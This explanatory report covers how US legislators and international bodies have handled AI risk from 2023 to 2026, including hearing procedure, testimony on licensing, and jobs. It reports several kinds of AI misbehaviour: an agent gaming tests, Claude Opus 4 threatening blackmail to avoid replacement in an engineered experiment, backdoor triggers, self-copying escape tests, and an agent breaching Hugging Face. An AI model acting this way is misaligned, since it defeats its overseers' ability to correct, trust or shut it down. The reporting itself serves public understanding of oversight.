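# Political responses to AI risk: legislative hearings and the international governance of advanced AI

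## What does it mean to control AI, and what can a legislative hearing do?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as answering questions, writing software or recognizing faces. Since 2023, legislators in the United States and elsewhere have questioned researchers, officials and the companies that build the most capable systems about how AI may affect jobs, privacy and human survival. Governments have also set up expert panels, signed declarations and opened talks with one another, but none of the leading AI powers has accepted a binding limit on advanced AI. Much of the debate concerns "control", which speakers use to mean several different things. Some of the confusion comes from how developers make these systems.

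### How developers build and use a frontier model

Most of the political argument is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts with random weights. Given a stretch of text, the network predicts the next word or word fragment. An algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. The total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Some lawmakers use training compute as a rough stand-in for capability.

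After this first stage, the model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In a second stage, people or other AI models grade the model's answers, and developers also give it problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. An algorithm adjusts the weights again to make highly graded outputs more likely.

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it replies, an AI agent keeps working. To make an agent, a developer runs the model in a loop. Software gives the model a task and a list of tools, such as a web browser and an email account. The model outputs an instruction to use one of the tools, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model outputs the next instruction. *AI explained*, a July 2026 UN News article by Dickinson, describes agents that plan tasks, write software and finish complex assignments with little or no human oversight.

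Developers write instructions for their models, sometimes at great length, but the network processes an instruction as more text, and nothing in its weights guarantees that the output will comply. Engineers also cannot determine what a finished model will pursue by inspecting it, because its tendencies are spread across billions of unlabeled numbers that researchers can only partly interpret. Grading can also reward the wrong behavior. If a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by tampering with the tests. The developer cannot tell from the score alone which it did, and training strengthens whichever behavior scored well.

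Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Alignment failures matter more as AI agents gain access to money, code and infrastructure. The worst outcome that researchers discuss is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system. Dickinson, summarizing a UN expert panel's findings, describes a milder version, in which AI could become harder to monitor and govern as it grows more autonomous, unless safeguards are strengthened. Others describe loss of control as an existential threat, meaning that it could lead to human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its future.

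Automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors, makes the timing harder to judge. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, people have less time to test any of them. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

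### Superintelligence and "super intelligence"

Wang warned about superintelligence, which in the industry and most research means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, the White House has used almost the same phrase for AI in general.

President Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, according to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). On September 22, 2026, he told the UN General Assembly that American documents would from then on say "Super Intelligence", or SI. An executive order issued a week later directs the executive branch to use the new term as far as the law permits and to stop acknowledging the old one. A State Department official also told American diplomats to use "SI" in all remarks and positions, so the term now appears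 in international talks.

The technology has not changed. The order's definition, which Giella quotes, points to the existing statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define. An ordinary spam filter would qualify. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. The order also gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

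Usage is uneven so far. In an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence for science", Giella found "AI" in half of the 12 projects listed. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep using "AI". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near actual superintelligence. These different uses could cause misunderstanding. In early December, while the White House was promoting a competition for children to explore "super intelligence", Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, by which he did not mean the technology the children were using.

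### Three senses of control

When a senator asks a chief executive whether AI is under control, the question may be about engineering, meaning whether operators can correct, restrain and shut down a system. "Loss of control" refers to losing this ability, which depends on alignment, monitoring and limits on what an agent can access. A legislature can require a company to have this kind of control, but it cannot provide the missing techniques by passing a law.

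The senator may instead be asking who is in charge of the company. Governments can control developers through licensing, which requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a model. They can use export controls to limit sales abroad, mainly of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. They can also require pacing, which limits how fast AI capabilities grow without necessarily stopping development.

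Federal policy in the United States has mostly been lighter than that. In his June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump refused to burden the industry with heavy regulation and set up a voluntary framework instead. Under this framework, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA), the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide which new models count as frontier models. Developers may ask in advance whether a model in progress is likely to qualify. heise online describes the companies as "voluntold", which suggests that declining may be harder in practice than on paper.

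Control can also mean that states govern the technology together. No single government has authority over every developer, but only a few governments matter most. According to the UN panel's figures, as reported by Dickinson, the United States holds about three-quarters of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers and China holds about 15 percent. An agreement between the two countries would cover roughly 90 percent of that computing power.

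Controlling AI in one sense does not ensure control in the others. A government could take over every AI laboratory on its territory and still be unable to stop a misaligned agent. A company could have perfect control of its agent and use it to attack a competitor. Some remedies also conflict with each other. One danger on the UN panel's list is that very few governments and companies will hold powerful AI systems. Handing all frontier models to one state agency would increase government control over industry but worsen that danger.

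### What happens at a hearing

Legislators mostly pursue these questions through hearings, in which a committee takes testimony from invited witnesses, normally in public. In the US Congress, the committee's chair, who always belongs to the majority party, decides which subjects get a hearing.

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) divides hearings into four types. Legislative hearings gather information for a bill, which may not have been drafted yet. Oversight hearings review how the executive branch carries out policy. Investigative hearings examine allegations of wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and confirmation hearings consider the president's nominees. The types overlap, and a committee doesn't have to legislate after a hearing. Congress uses oversight mainly to watch federal agencies, but the methods in the Service's *Congressional Oversight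 Manual* (2026) generally apply to private companies too.

Witnesses can testify only by invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide to arranging witnesses. Committees usually seek a range of views but may invite only people who share one opinion. In most Senate committees, minority-party members can call their own witnesses on at least one day if a majority of them ask in time. They seldom invoke this rule formally because the two parties typically agree on the witness list. The House minority has a similar right. The committee chair still picks the day and decides whether to administer an oath, and the majority may respond with another day of its own witnesses (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

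The choice of witnesses strongly affects a hearing's framing, meaning which causes, victims and remedies stand out. A hearing with three chief executives could leave a very different record from one with three laid-off illustrators, even if both had the same title.

Senate witnesses generally submit written testimony at least a day ahead and then summarize it aloud. Senators then ask questions, often alternating between the parties. In some committees each senator gets five minutes, which is little time to ask about how a company tests its models. Senators can also send further questions in writing, and the written answers may be more informative because a witness has time to consult the engineers. Committees must post a transcript or recording of an open meeting within 21 business days, according to the companion guide to testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

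Witnesses rarely testify under oath at legislative hearings, but do so more often at investigative and confirmation hearings. Most people invited to testify accept, partly because they can publicize their views. If someone declines, a standing committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear or hand over documents. In some committees the chair and the senior minority member can authorize a subpoena together, while others require a majority vote. A witness under subpoena may still refuse to give self-incriminating answers. According to *The Risky Fifth*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, a federal appeals court confirmed that right in *de la Torre v. Cassidy* in July 2026 but held that the witness must still appear.

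### Roundtables, briefings and markups

Several other kinds of meetings on Capitol Hill resemble hearings but work differently. At a roundtable, members and witnesses may sit in the same room and the same seats as at a hearing, but the formal rules do not apply. In April 2026, two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee held a joint roundtable on AI and American power. The committee's Democratic staff complained in a memo, *Republicans' Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee* (2026), that roundtables leave no official record, do not require an oath and give members no chance to move for a subpoena.

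The memo is partisan, so its account of Republican motives calls for some caution. But it supports its procedural point by quoting a Republican subcommittee chair, Glenn Grothman, who opened a different roundtable by explaining that members of both parties had been interrupting hearings with motions on unrelated topics. Both sides thus agree that the roundtable format keeps such motions out. Senate committees also use roundtables as an ordinary way to gather information, so calling a meeting a roundtable does not by itself show that anyone is avoiding scrutiny.

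A private briefing is even less formal. Members or staff hear from officials, companies or experts behind closed doors, which allows franker or more sensitive discussion, but the public can't check what was said. Committees that are investigating someone may hold a transcribed interview, which is also private but produces a written record. The law firm Wiley warns clients in an alert, *Oversight Risks Behind Closed Doors*, that committees have begun to film some of these interviews and post clips, and have referred witnesses to the Justice Department over statements they believed were false.

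In a markup, committee members propose and vote on amendments to a bill, then vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup unless they expect to win that last vote, so a markup is a far better sign of coming legislation than a hearing. A bill can even advance without a hearing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025).

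After markup, a bill still has most of the legislative process ahead of it. The House and Senate must pass identical text, and ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of 100 votes. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

A hearing by itself changes no law. The committee cannot use it to fine a developer or halt a training run, and members usually cannot test a company's technical claims on the spot. But they can get those claims on the public record under an executive's name, so that journalists and later committees can compare them with what the company does. They can also press a company to make a promise it would otherwise have avoided, and find out, before anyone votes on a draft bill, which parts of it would fail.

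### From expert panel to treaty

Between countries there is no common legislature, and governments choose among instruments that commit them to very different degrees.

| Instrument | What it produces | Who must approve it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports on the evidence | The governments that create it; the experts answer for the findings | None |
| Declaration | A joint statement of aims | The government of each signing country, usually without a vote in parliament | None; breaking it costs reputation |
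| Dialogue | Meetings and a record of views | The governments that convene it and attend | None |
| Treaty | Obligations between states | Each state, under its own constitution | Binding on the states that join |

A scientific panel assesses evidence for governments and has no power to regulate. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, created such a panel for AI in 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Dickinson describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory". Their work feeds into the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026. Member states discuss approaches there without having to adopt any.

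A binding international agreement creates legal obligations and usually takes the form of a treaty. States that join one generally want verification, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping the agreement. They also have to get the text through their own institutions, because a signature is seldom enough. In many countries, parliament must consent before the government can ratify.

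In the United States, the president negotiates a treaty and the Senate sends it to a committee, which may hold hearings on it. Approval then requires two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 vote, according to the Congressional Research Service. The House doesn't vote on the treaty, but it does vote on any new law needed to carry it out, such as one requiring AI companies to report their training runs. Presidents can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which can also bind the country under international law, but a later president can often withdraw from it just as easily.

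## How has Congress's questioning about control changed since 2023?

In 2023, senators from both parties asked AI executives what rules Congress should write, and several witnesses recommended licensing the most capable models. By 2025, the main question in Congress was how the United States could stay ahead of China, and a chief executive who had asked for a licensing agency now warned against requiring government approval. Members still raised loss of control, but increasingly as part of the rivalry with China.

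### May 2023: an offer to be licensed

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held the first of a series of hearings on AI on May 16, 2023. The chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording of what sounded like his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his floor speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Three witnesses testified under oath: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for criticizing current AI.

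The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows how easily a question about human survival could turn into one about jobs. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that the industry could do significant harm to the world in many ways and that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", but he did not say how.

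Altman was more specific with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might kill everyone, and to name two or three reforms in plain English. Altman wanted a new agency that could grant and revoke licenses for any development effort above a certain level of capability. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit the results.

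Marcus asked for a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to medicines, an agency that could recall a model after release, and more money for safety research. Montgomery wanted companies to disclose what data they train on and how their models perform, and she wanted Congress to define the riskiest uses of AI.

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pushed hardest for licensing AI. He said nobody can just decide to build a nuclear power plant, because a commission has to license it first. Altman and Marcus agreed that AI needed both licensing and an agency. Montgomery opposed a new agency and would accept licenses only for some tools, since IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. She softened later, answering "Oh, absolutely" when the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker asked whether she could imagine a need for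 a specialized monitoring agency.

Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, saw a problem with IBM's approach: the same model can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it is hard for a regulator to sort models by use. A rule about uses would also miss a model that escaped its developers' control during testing, before anyone had put it to use. But Hirono also found it hard to picture a licensing scheme that could cover so broad a technology.

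Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked where licensing should start. Altman answered that a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to set, though regulators would have to move it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on dangerous capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents or manipulating people's beliefs. He wanted lighter treatment for small companies, individual researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for others to use and modify. He also told Hirono that the license was meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and not for what existing models could do. OpenAI was therefore volunteering for a strict rule on its future products, and the proposal placed little burden on the company at the time.

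Marcus also supported an international agency for AI, and suggested a neutral international body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. When Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, asked how such an agency would get authority over every company, Marcus said the diplomacy was beyond his role. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent and thought American influence over the chip supply chain could get other countries to adopt common standards. Graham warned that no arrangement would work unless it dealt with China.

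### July 2023: kill switches and recalls

Ten weeks later, on July 25, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. By then, Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he wanted it to fund defenses against systems that escape human control, including any that resist being turned off. He welcomed the voluntary safety commitments that seven companies had just made at the White House, but called them unspecific and unenforceable.

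Russell had spent most of the previous decade studying how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. He proposed a mandatory kill switch, which operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. He also wanted the government to order companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company could sell the system again only after showing that it would never repeat the violation. Russell expected the threat of going out of business to make developers study how their own systems work, or redesign those they could not understand. He favored this indirect method partly because no agency could match the industry's spending. He estimated that about $10 billion a month was going into AGI startups.

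Amodei focused on biology, warning that within two or three years AI might be able to supply the missing steps that kept most people from making biological weapons. He expected danger from truly autonomous systems somewhat later. He asked Congress to require safety tests before release, including tests by outside experts and government specialists, and did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one ran them. When Blumenthal asked about requiring that systems can be shut down, Amodei agreed that tests alone would not be enough. He said the science was so immature that a dangerous system would probably pass at least once, so someone needed the power to recall or modify it.

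Bengio recommended licenses too. He estimated that good regulation might make a rogue AI about a hundred times less likely, but he did not explain the calculation, and he stressed that some risk would remain. He wanted nonprofit laboratories in several allied countries to develop countermeasures for that remaining risk. Spreading the work would protect the group if one government stopped being democratic. Some of this research would have to stay secret, but basic safety rules should apply everywhere. Bengio said the United States needed to reach agreement on those rules with China first.

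Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was concerned with a different kind of control and began by asking who owned the technology. Amodei confirmed that press reports of Google investing $300 million for at least a tenth of Anthropic were broadly correct. Hawley feared a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and behaved like governments.

Some experts had called for a pause in AI development, but Blumenthal doubted it would happen because companies were in a gold rush. The other proposals all assumed that development would continue while regulators tested, licensed and recalled AI products.

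### The closed forums

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who then led the Senate majority, thought ordinary hearings were not enough. He organized a series of "Insight Forums" with two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and another Democrat, Martin Heinrich. Tech Policy Press's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* lists the planned subjects, from copyright to "doomsday scenarios". The forums took place behind closed doors (Axios, 2023), though some participants released their written statements.

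The eighth forum, on December 6, 2023, addressed loss of control directly. Schumer set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for possible solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI could escape human control. In his *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general AI systems, and that policymakers could not rely on the methods they had used for other technologies over the past 50 years. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, disagreed. In her *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), she traced most doomsday scenarios to fears of a "God-like" AI and called it misleading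 to claim that developers were playing God.

Schumer did not publicly choose between them. In his *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), he described as common ground the view that AI promised enormous benefits if managed well and posed immediate and long-term risks if left unchecked. He told reporters that the panelists had been calmer than many AI experts had been in their public warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. By the end of the series, he was calling comprehensive bipartisan legislation "exceedingly ambitious", as Fortune (2023) reported.

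### September 2024: people who had left the companies

In 2023, senators relied heavily on executives to describe their own precautions. Altman, for instance, testified that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. On September 17, 2024, Blumenthal's subcommittee questioned former company insiders, who could now speak more freely. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists four witnesses: Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google AI scientist; and David Evan Harris, an adviser to a California technology and democracy group.

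Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, reminded senators in his *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that companies like OpenAI were raising billions of dollars to build AGI, which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the hearing he said that security "was not prioritized" while he was at OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024).

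A company can test a model carefully and still guard it badly, so this did not contradict what Altman had said about testing. But poor security undermines almost every remedy from 2023. Withdrawing a license, for example, would not recover a stolen model. As Amodei explained in July of that year, a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user or change the model's behavior, but it can do neither once somebody else has a copy.

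The panel wanted federal regulation and, according to an attendee's account in Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, thought it could still make a difference.

### May 2025: Altman changes his position

Republicans won the Senate majority in the November 2024 elections and took over the committee chairs. Altman returned on May 8, 2025, to testify before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, at a hearing on American competitiveness in AI. The other witnesses were Lisa Su, who runs the chip designer AMD; Michael Intrator, who runs CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft. All four worked for companies with a commercial stake in building more AI.

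*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a satirical account by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the testimony word for word. Comparing these quotations with the 2023 record shows how much Altman's position had changed.

| Question | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Should the government approve powerful models in advance? | Yes, through a new agency that can also withdraw its approval | No; this would be "disastrous" |
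| Should a federal body set standards? | Yes, including tests that a model must pass before release | "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." |
| What could go wrong? | The technology itself | Policy could "go too far" |

Summaries of Altman's first answer differ. According to one that thezvi quotes, he rejected any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. According to another, by Peter Wildeford, he rejected a requirement for government approval. Wildeford's version is narrower, since a company could oppose government approval and still accept a duty to test. Even so, government approval was the core of what Altman had proposed two years earlier.

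Altman still supported some regulation. He agreed with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, that rules should depend on the level of risk. When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether he wanted no rules at all, Altman said that some policy was good. He attributed his new caution to having learned more about how the world works. thezvi suspected that he was representing his business and adapting to a new political mood. Both explanations could be true, and the hearing alone is not enough to tell which mattered more. The license had also become less hypothetical, because in 2023 it was meant for future systems, and by 2025 OpenAI was two years closer to building them.

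The senators' questions had changed too. thezvi counted almost no mentions of catastrophic risk and none of human extinction. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked about the killer machines of the *Terminator* films and said he slept better knowing the four executives were in charge. He then asked each for the five words they most needed from government to win the AI race. Cruz presented the choice as entrepreneurial freedom or "the command and control policies of Europe".

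### June 2025: two races with China

Seven weeks later, on June 25, 2025, the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on both the rivalry with China and loss of control. Its chair, Michigan Republican John Moolenaar, described a new Cold War with AI at its center. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He wanted companies to hold back any AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe.

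Mark Beall, who had helped set up the Pentagon's AI center and now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage, which he considered an old kind of contest with new tools. The other was the race toward superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". He asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure how likely AI systems were to escape control or be used as weapons (*Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing on limiting the danger, provided each side could verify the other's actions.

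Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the race was necessary but not sufficient. He described an experiment in which his company had its model Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional business. Emails available to the model implied that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major laboratory did similar things in tests, but that nobody had seen this behavior in the real world. The experiment shows that such behavior is possible, but because engineers built the situation to be extreme, it gives little evidence of how often the behavior would occur in ordinary use.

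Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried. Clark said no, because American companies looked for these problems and published what they found. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said it could, and that Anthropic's research had shown that a developer can train a model to act normally until it encounters a trigger phrase. He said one of Anthropic's teams would need about a month to check an outside model for such a trigger. Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt a lot better.

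Clark recommended stricter export controls on advanced chips and more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office. Neither he nor Beall proposed a licensing agency, the idea that had dominated the 2023 hearings.

### Would safety rules hand the lead to China?

The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank. He worried that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over everything that might go wrong. The argument behind this worry assumes that the country that leads in AI will gain great economic and military power, and that the American lead is small enough that a delay could lose it. It also assumes that safety rules cause delay and that Beijing will not slow its own developers to match. If all of this is true, a safety rule adopted in Washington shifts power toward an authoritarian government and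 makes nobody safer.

Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, pressed Clark on the third step, saying that safety and speed seemed to conflict. Clark compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have seat belts and airbags, and said that Anthropic had seen no such tradeoff so far. The comparison works best for faults that customers notice. A buyer is unlikely to notice a hidden trigger, and Clark had just told Dunn that finding one takes a month. Some safety work does take time, and a month's delay matters little if the lead is measured in years but more if it is measured in months.

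Beall argued instead that the distance between the two countries is what matters in a race, so the United States can take some care if it also slows China down. Amodei had made nearly the same case in 2023, when he said that control of the chip supply chain would give America "breathing room" to set rigorous standards for its own companies. This argument depends on effective export controls, but Beall himself cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth some $2 billion, into China in the previous year.

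The claim that Beijing would not slow down rested on weaker evidence. Mahnken said only that he suspected no similar conversation about risk was happening in China. Clark testified that the Chinese company DeepSeek tested its models for conformity with Communist Party doctrine and made no safety interventions beyond that. He had studied the models, but he also worked for a competitor. Neither man's testimony could establish what the Chinese government would do if Washington offered an agreement.

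A deeper objection is that both countries lose Beall's second race if the first to build superintelligence cannot control it. An American system that nobody can switch off would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one. People can accept this objection without trusting Beijing, though they must believe that control could fail. Beall wanted the United States to win the commercial race and saw no contradiction in also talking to China.

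Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, assumed the opposite at the same hearing. He expected the first country to reach superintelligence to become the superpower of the century, and wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Hurrying makes sense if the winner can control what it builds, but otherwise it brings disaster closer. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether developers will solve the engineering problem of control in time, rather than about China.

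Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted the United States both to win and to reach an agreement, like the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, that would limit the most extreme uses of AI. He asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable. Mahnken replied that the world was very far from such an agreement because the development of AI was still so uncertain.

### Who asks about control now

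Congress continued to discuss AI in several formats in 2026. The Senate Commerce Committee titled its March 3 hearing "Less Hype, More Help", whereas the May 2023 hearing was subtitled "Rules for Artificial Intelligence". The House Oversight Committee held its roundtable on April 16. In late April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel that included researchers from China, who had been discussed at earlier hearings but had not spoken at them. Sanders caucuses with the Democrats, who were then in the minority, so he could not have called a formal committee hearing on his own.

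In July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Russell had said in 2023 that breaking into other computers was one of two events that should trigger a mandatory kill switch, but Congress had not made his proposal law. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, plans another hearing for January 2027.

The witness lists changed along with the questions. Independent scientists were prominent in 2023 and former employees in 2024. The Commerce panel of May 2025 had neither, and no witness had a professional reason to dispute the executives' claims about safety. The House select committee brought in defense and policy specialists, who were more willing to discuss loss of control, but mainly as a national security issue. In 2023 senators asked what a company should have to prove before releasing a model, while two years later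 members more often asked what the government should do to help American companies stay ahead.

Party explains only some of this. In May 2023, Graham, a Republican, argued hardest for a license, and Hirono, a Democrat, doubted that anyone could design one. In 2025, Democrats such as Schatz, Krishnamoorthi and Moulton pressed harder for safeguards, while Cruz treated regulation as the main threat to American leadership. But the question about blackmail came from Dunn, a Republican, and Johnson, another Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention.

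The hearings are also an imperfect measure of opinion. The Judiciary subcommittee had set out to write rules, the Commerce hearing was about competitiveness, and the select committee exists to study China. Some members may have changed their minds about control, but many of those who asked about licensing in 2023 were not at the 2025 hearings.

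## How have legislators framed job loss and privacy?

In May 2023, Blumenthal guessed that Altman's worst fear about AI might concern jobs. Job loss and privacy are easier for Congress to discuss than human extinction because committees already oversee employment, banking and consumer protection, and voters can describe a layoff or a misuse of personal data without imagining a future technology. Senators from both parties have taken up both subjects, but they disagree about who is to blame, and their remedies range from new survey questions to a tax on AI.

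### Three accounts of what AI does to work

One framing, which Hawley adopts, is that employers use AI to replace people. In a statement released by Senator Mark Warner's office (2025), Hawley said that AI was already replacing American workers and that experts expected it to raise unemployment to as much as 10–20 percent within five years. Amodei had given the same range in an interview that May. In this framing, employees are the victims, the companies that automate their work are to blame, and the first remedy is to make those companies disclose what they are doing.

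In another account, employers can't find enough skilled workers, and AI lets the ones they have do more. Ken Clark, who runs the workforce board for Indianapolis, described a new hospital where AI will summarize patient records so that nurses can spend more time with patients. He told a Senate subcommittee in July 2026 that the country plainly needs more nurses, according to the transcript in Rev's *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*. In this account, nobody is much to blame. People without the right skills lose out, so the remedy is training.

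Several senators favor training without describing a shortage. Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, said at an October 2025 hearing that Americans needed training to stay competitive, according to the CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, opened a September 2024 hearing by recalling an earlier conclusion that the economy would benefit from AI only if it had a well-trained workforce, according to the record of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, introduced a bill in February 2026 to spend more on training, according to his office. Training suits a shortage well but does less for people whose whole occupation is shrinking, unless another occupation is hiring.

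The third account is about who profits from AI. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, fears that AI will enrich a handful of people who are already very rich, and wants to tax it to pay for free education, apprenticeships and new jobs. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also asked who would benefit, citing a Goldman Sachs forecast of $7 trillion in investment and economic activity, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). But he complained about "doom-and-gloom predictions" of mass displacement, and his bill would collect data rather than impose a tax.

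These accounts can be true at the same time. AI could relieve a shortage of nurses while replacing customer service agents, and the owners of AI companies could take most of the gains even if nobody lost a job.

### The Banking Committee hearing of June 2026

All three accounts came up at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026. The committee's official notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), gave the hearing the subtitle "Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". The chair, South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, presented AI mainly as a way to lower the cost of living. He asked whether it could save a family time and money on a mortgage or protect an older person from fraud. In his opening remarks, published in the committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026), he said that workers needed tools and training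 and that affordable services would come from entrepreneurs instead of "government bureaucracy". Before supporting any regulation, he wanted to know whether it would make it harder for a community bank to lend or a startup to grow.

Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the companies and the Trump administration. She listed jobs third among the harms, after electricity bills and the risk that heavily indebted AI companies would set off a financial crash (Senate Banking Committee, *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks*, 2026). She then used her question time to ask about chips and bailouts. Three days earlier, in a letter asking for a further hearing with administration officials, she had complained about power bills, cyberattacks, debt and chip exports but had not mentioned job loss (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

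The committee's responsibilities probably explain much of this. It oversees banks and the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, while the HELP Committee handles training and employment. Warren asked Scott to schedule a markup for three bills, all about chips. Two of the four witnesses also focused on trade and security. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, answered Warren's questions about China. Mike Flynn spoke for a trade group of 80 technology companies, and *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026) mentions job growth mainly as a benefit of selling American technology abroad.

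The other two witnesses disagreed about AI's effect on jobs. Sarah Myers West helps lead the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In her *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2026), she argued that workers could lose whether or not the AI boom lasts. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers. If the expected revenue never arrives, a crash would eliminate jobs across the economy and shrink pensions. If it does arrive, she expects much of it to come from replacing workers or paying them less. She wanted Congress to investigate how AI companies finance themselves and to stop what she considered a bailout already under way.

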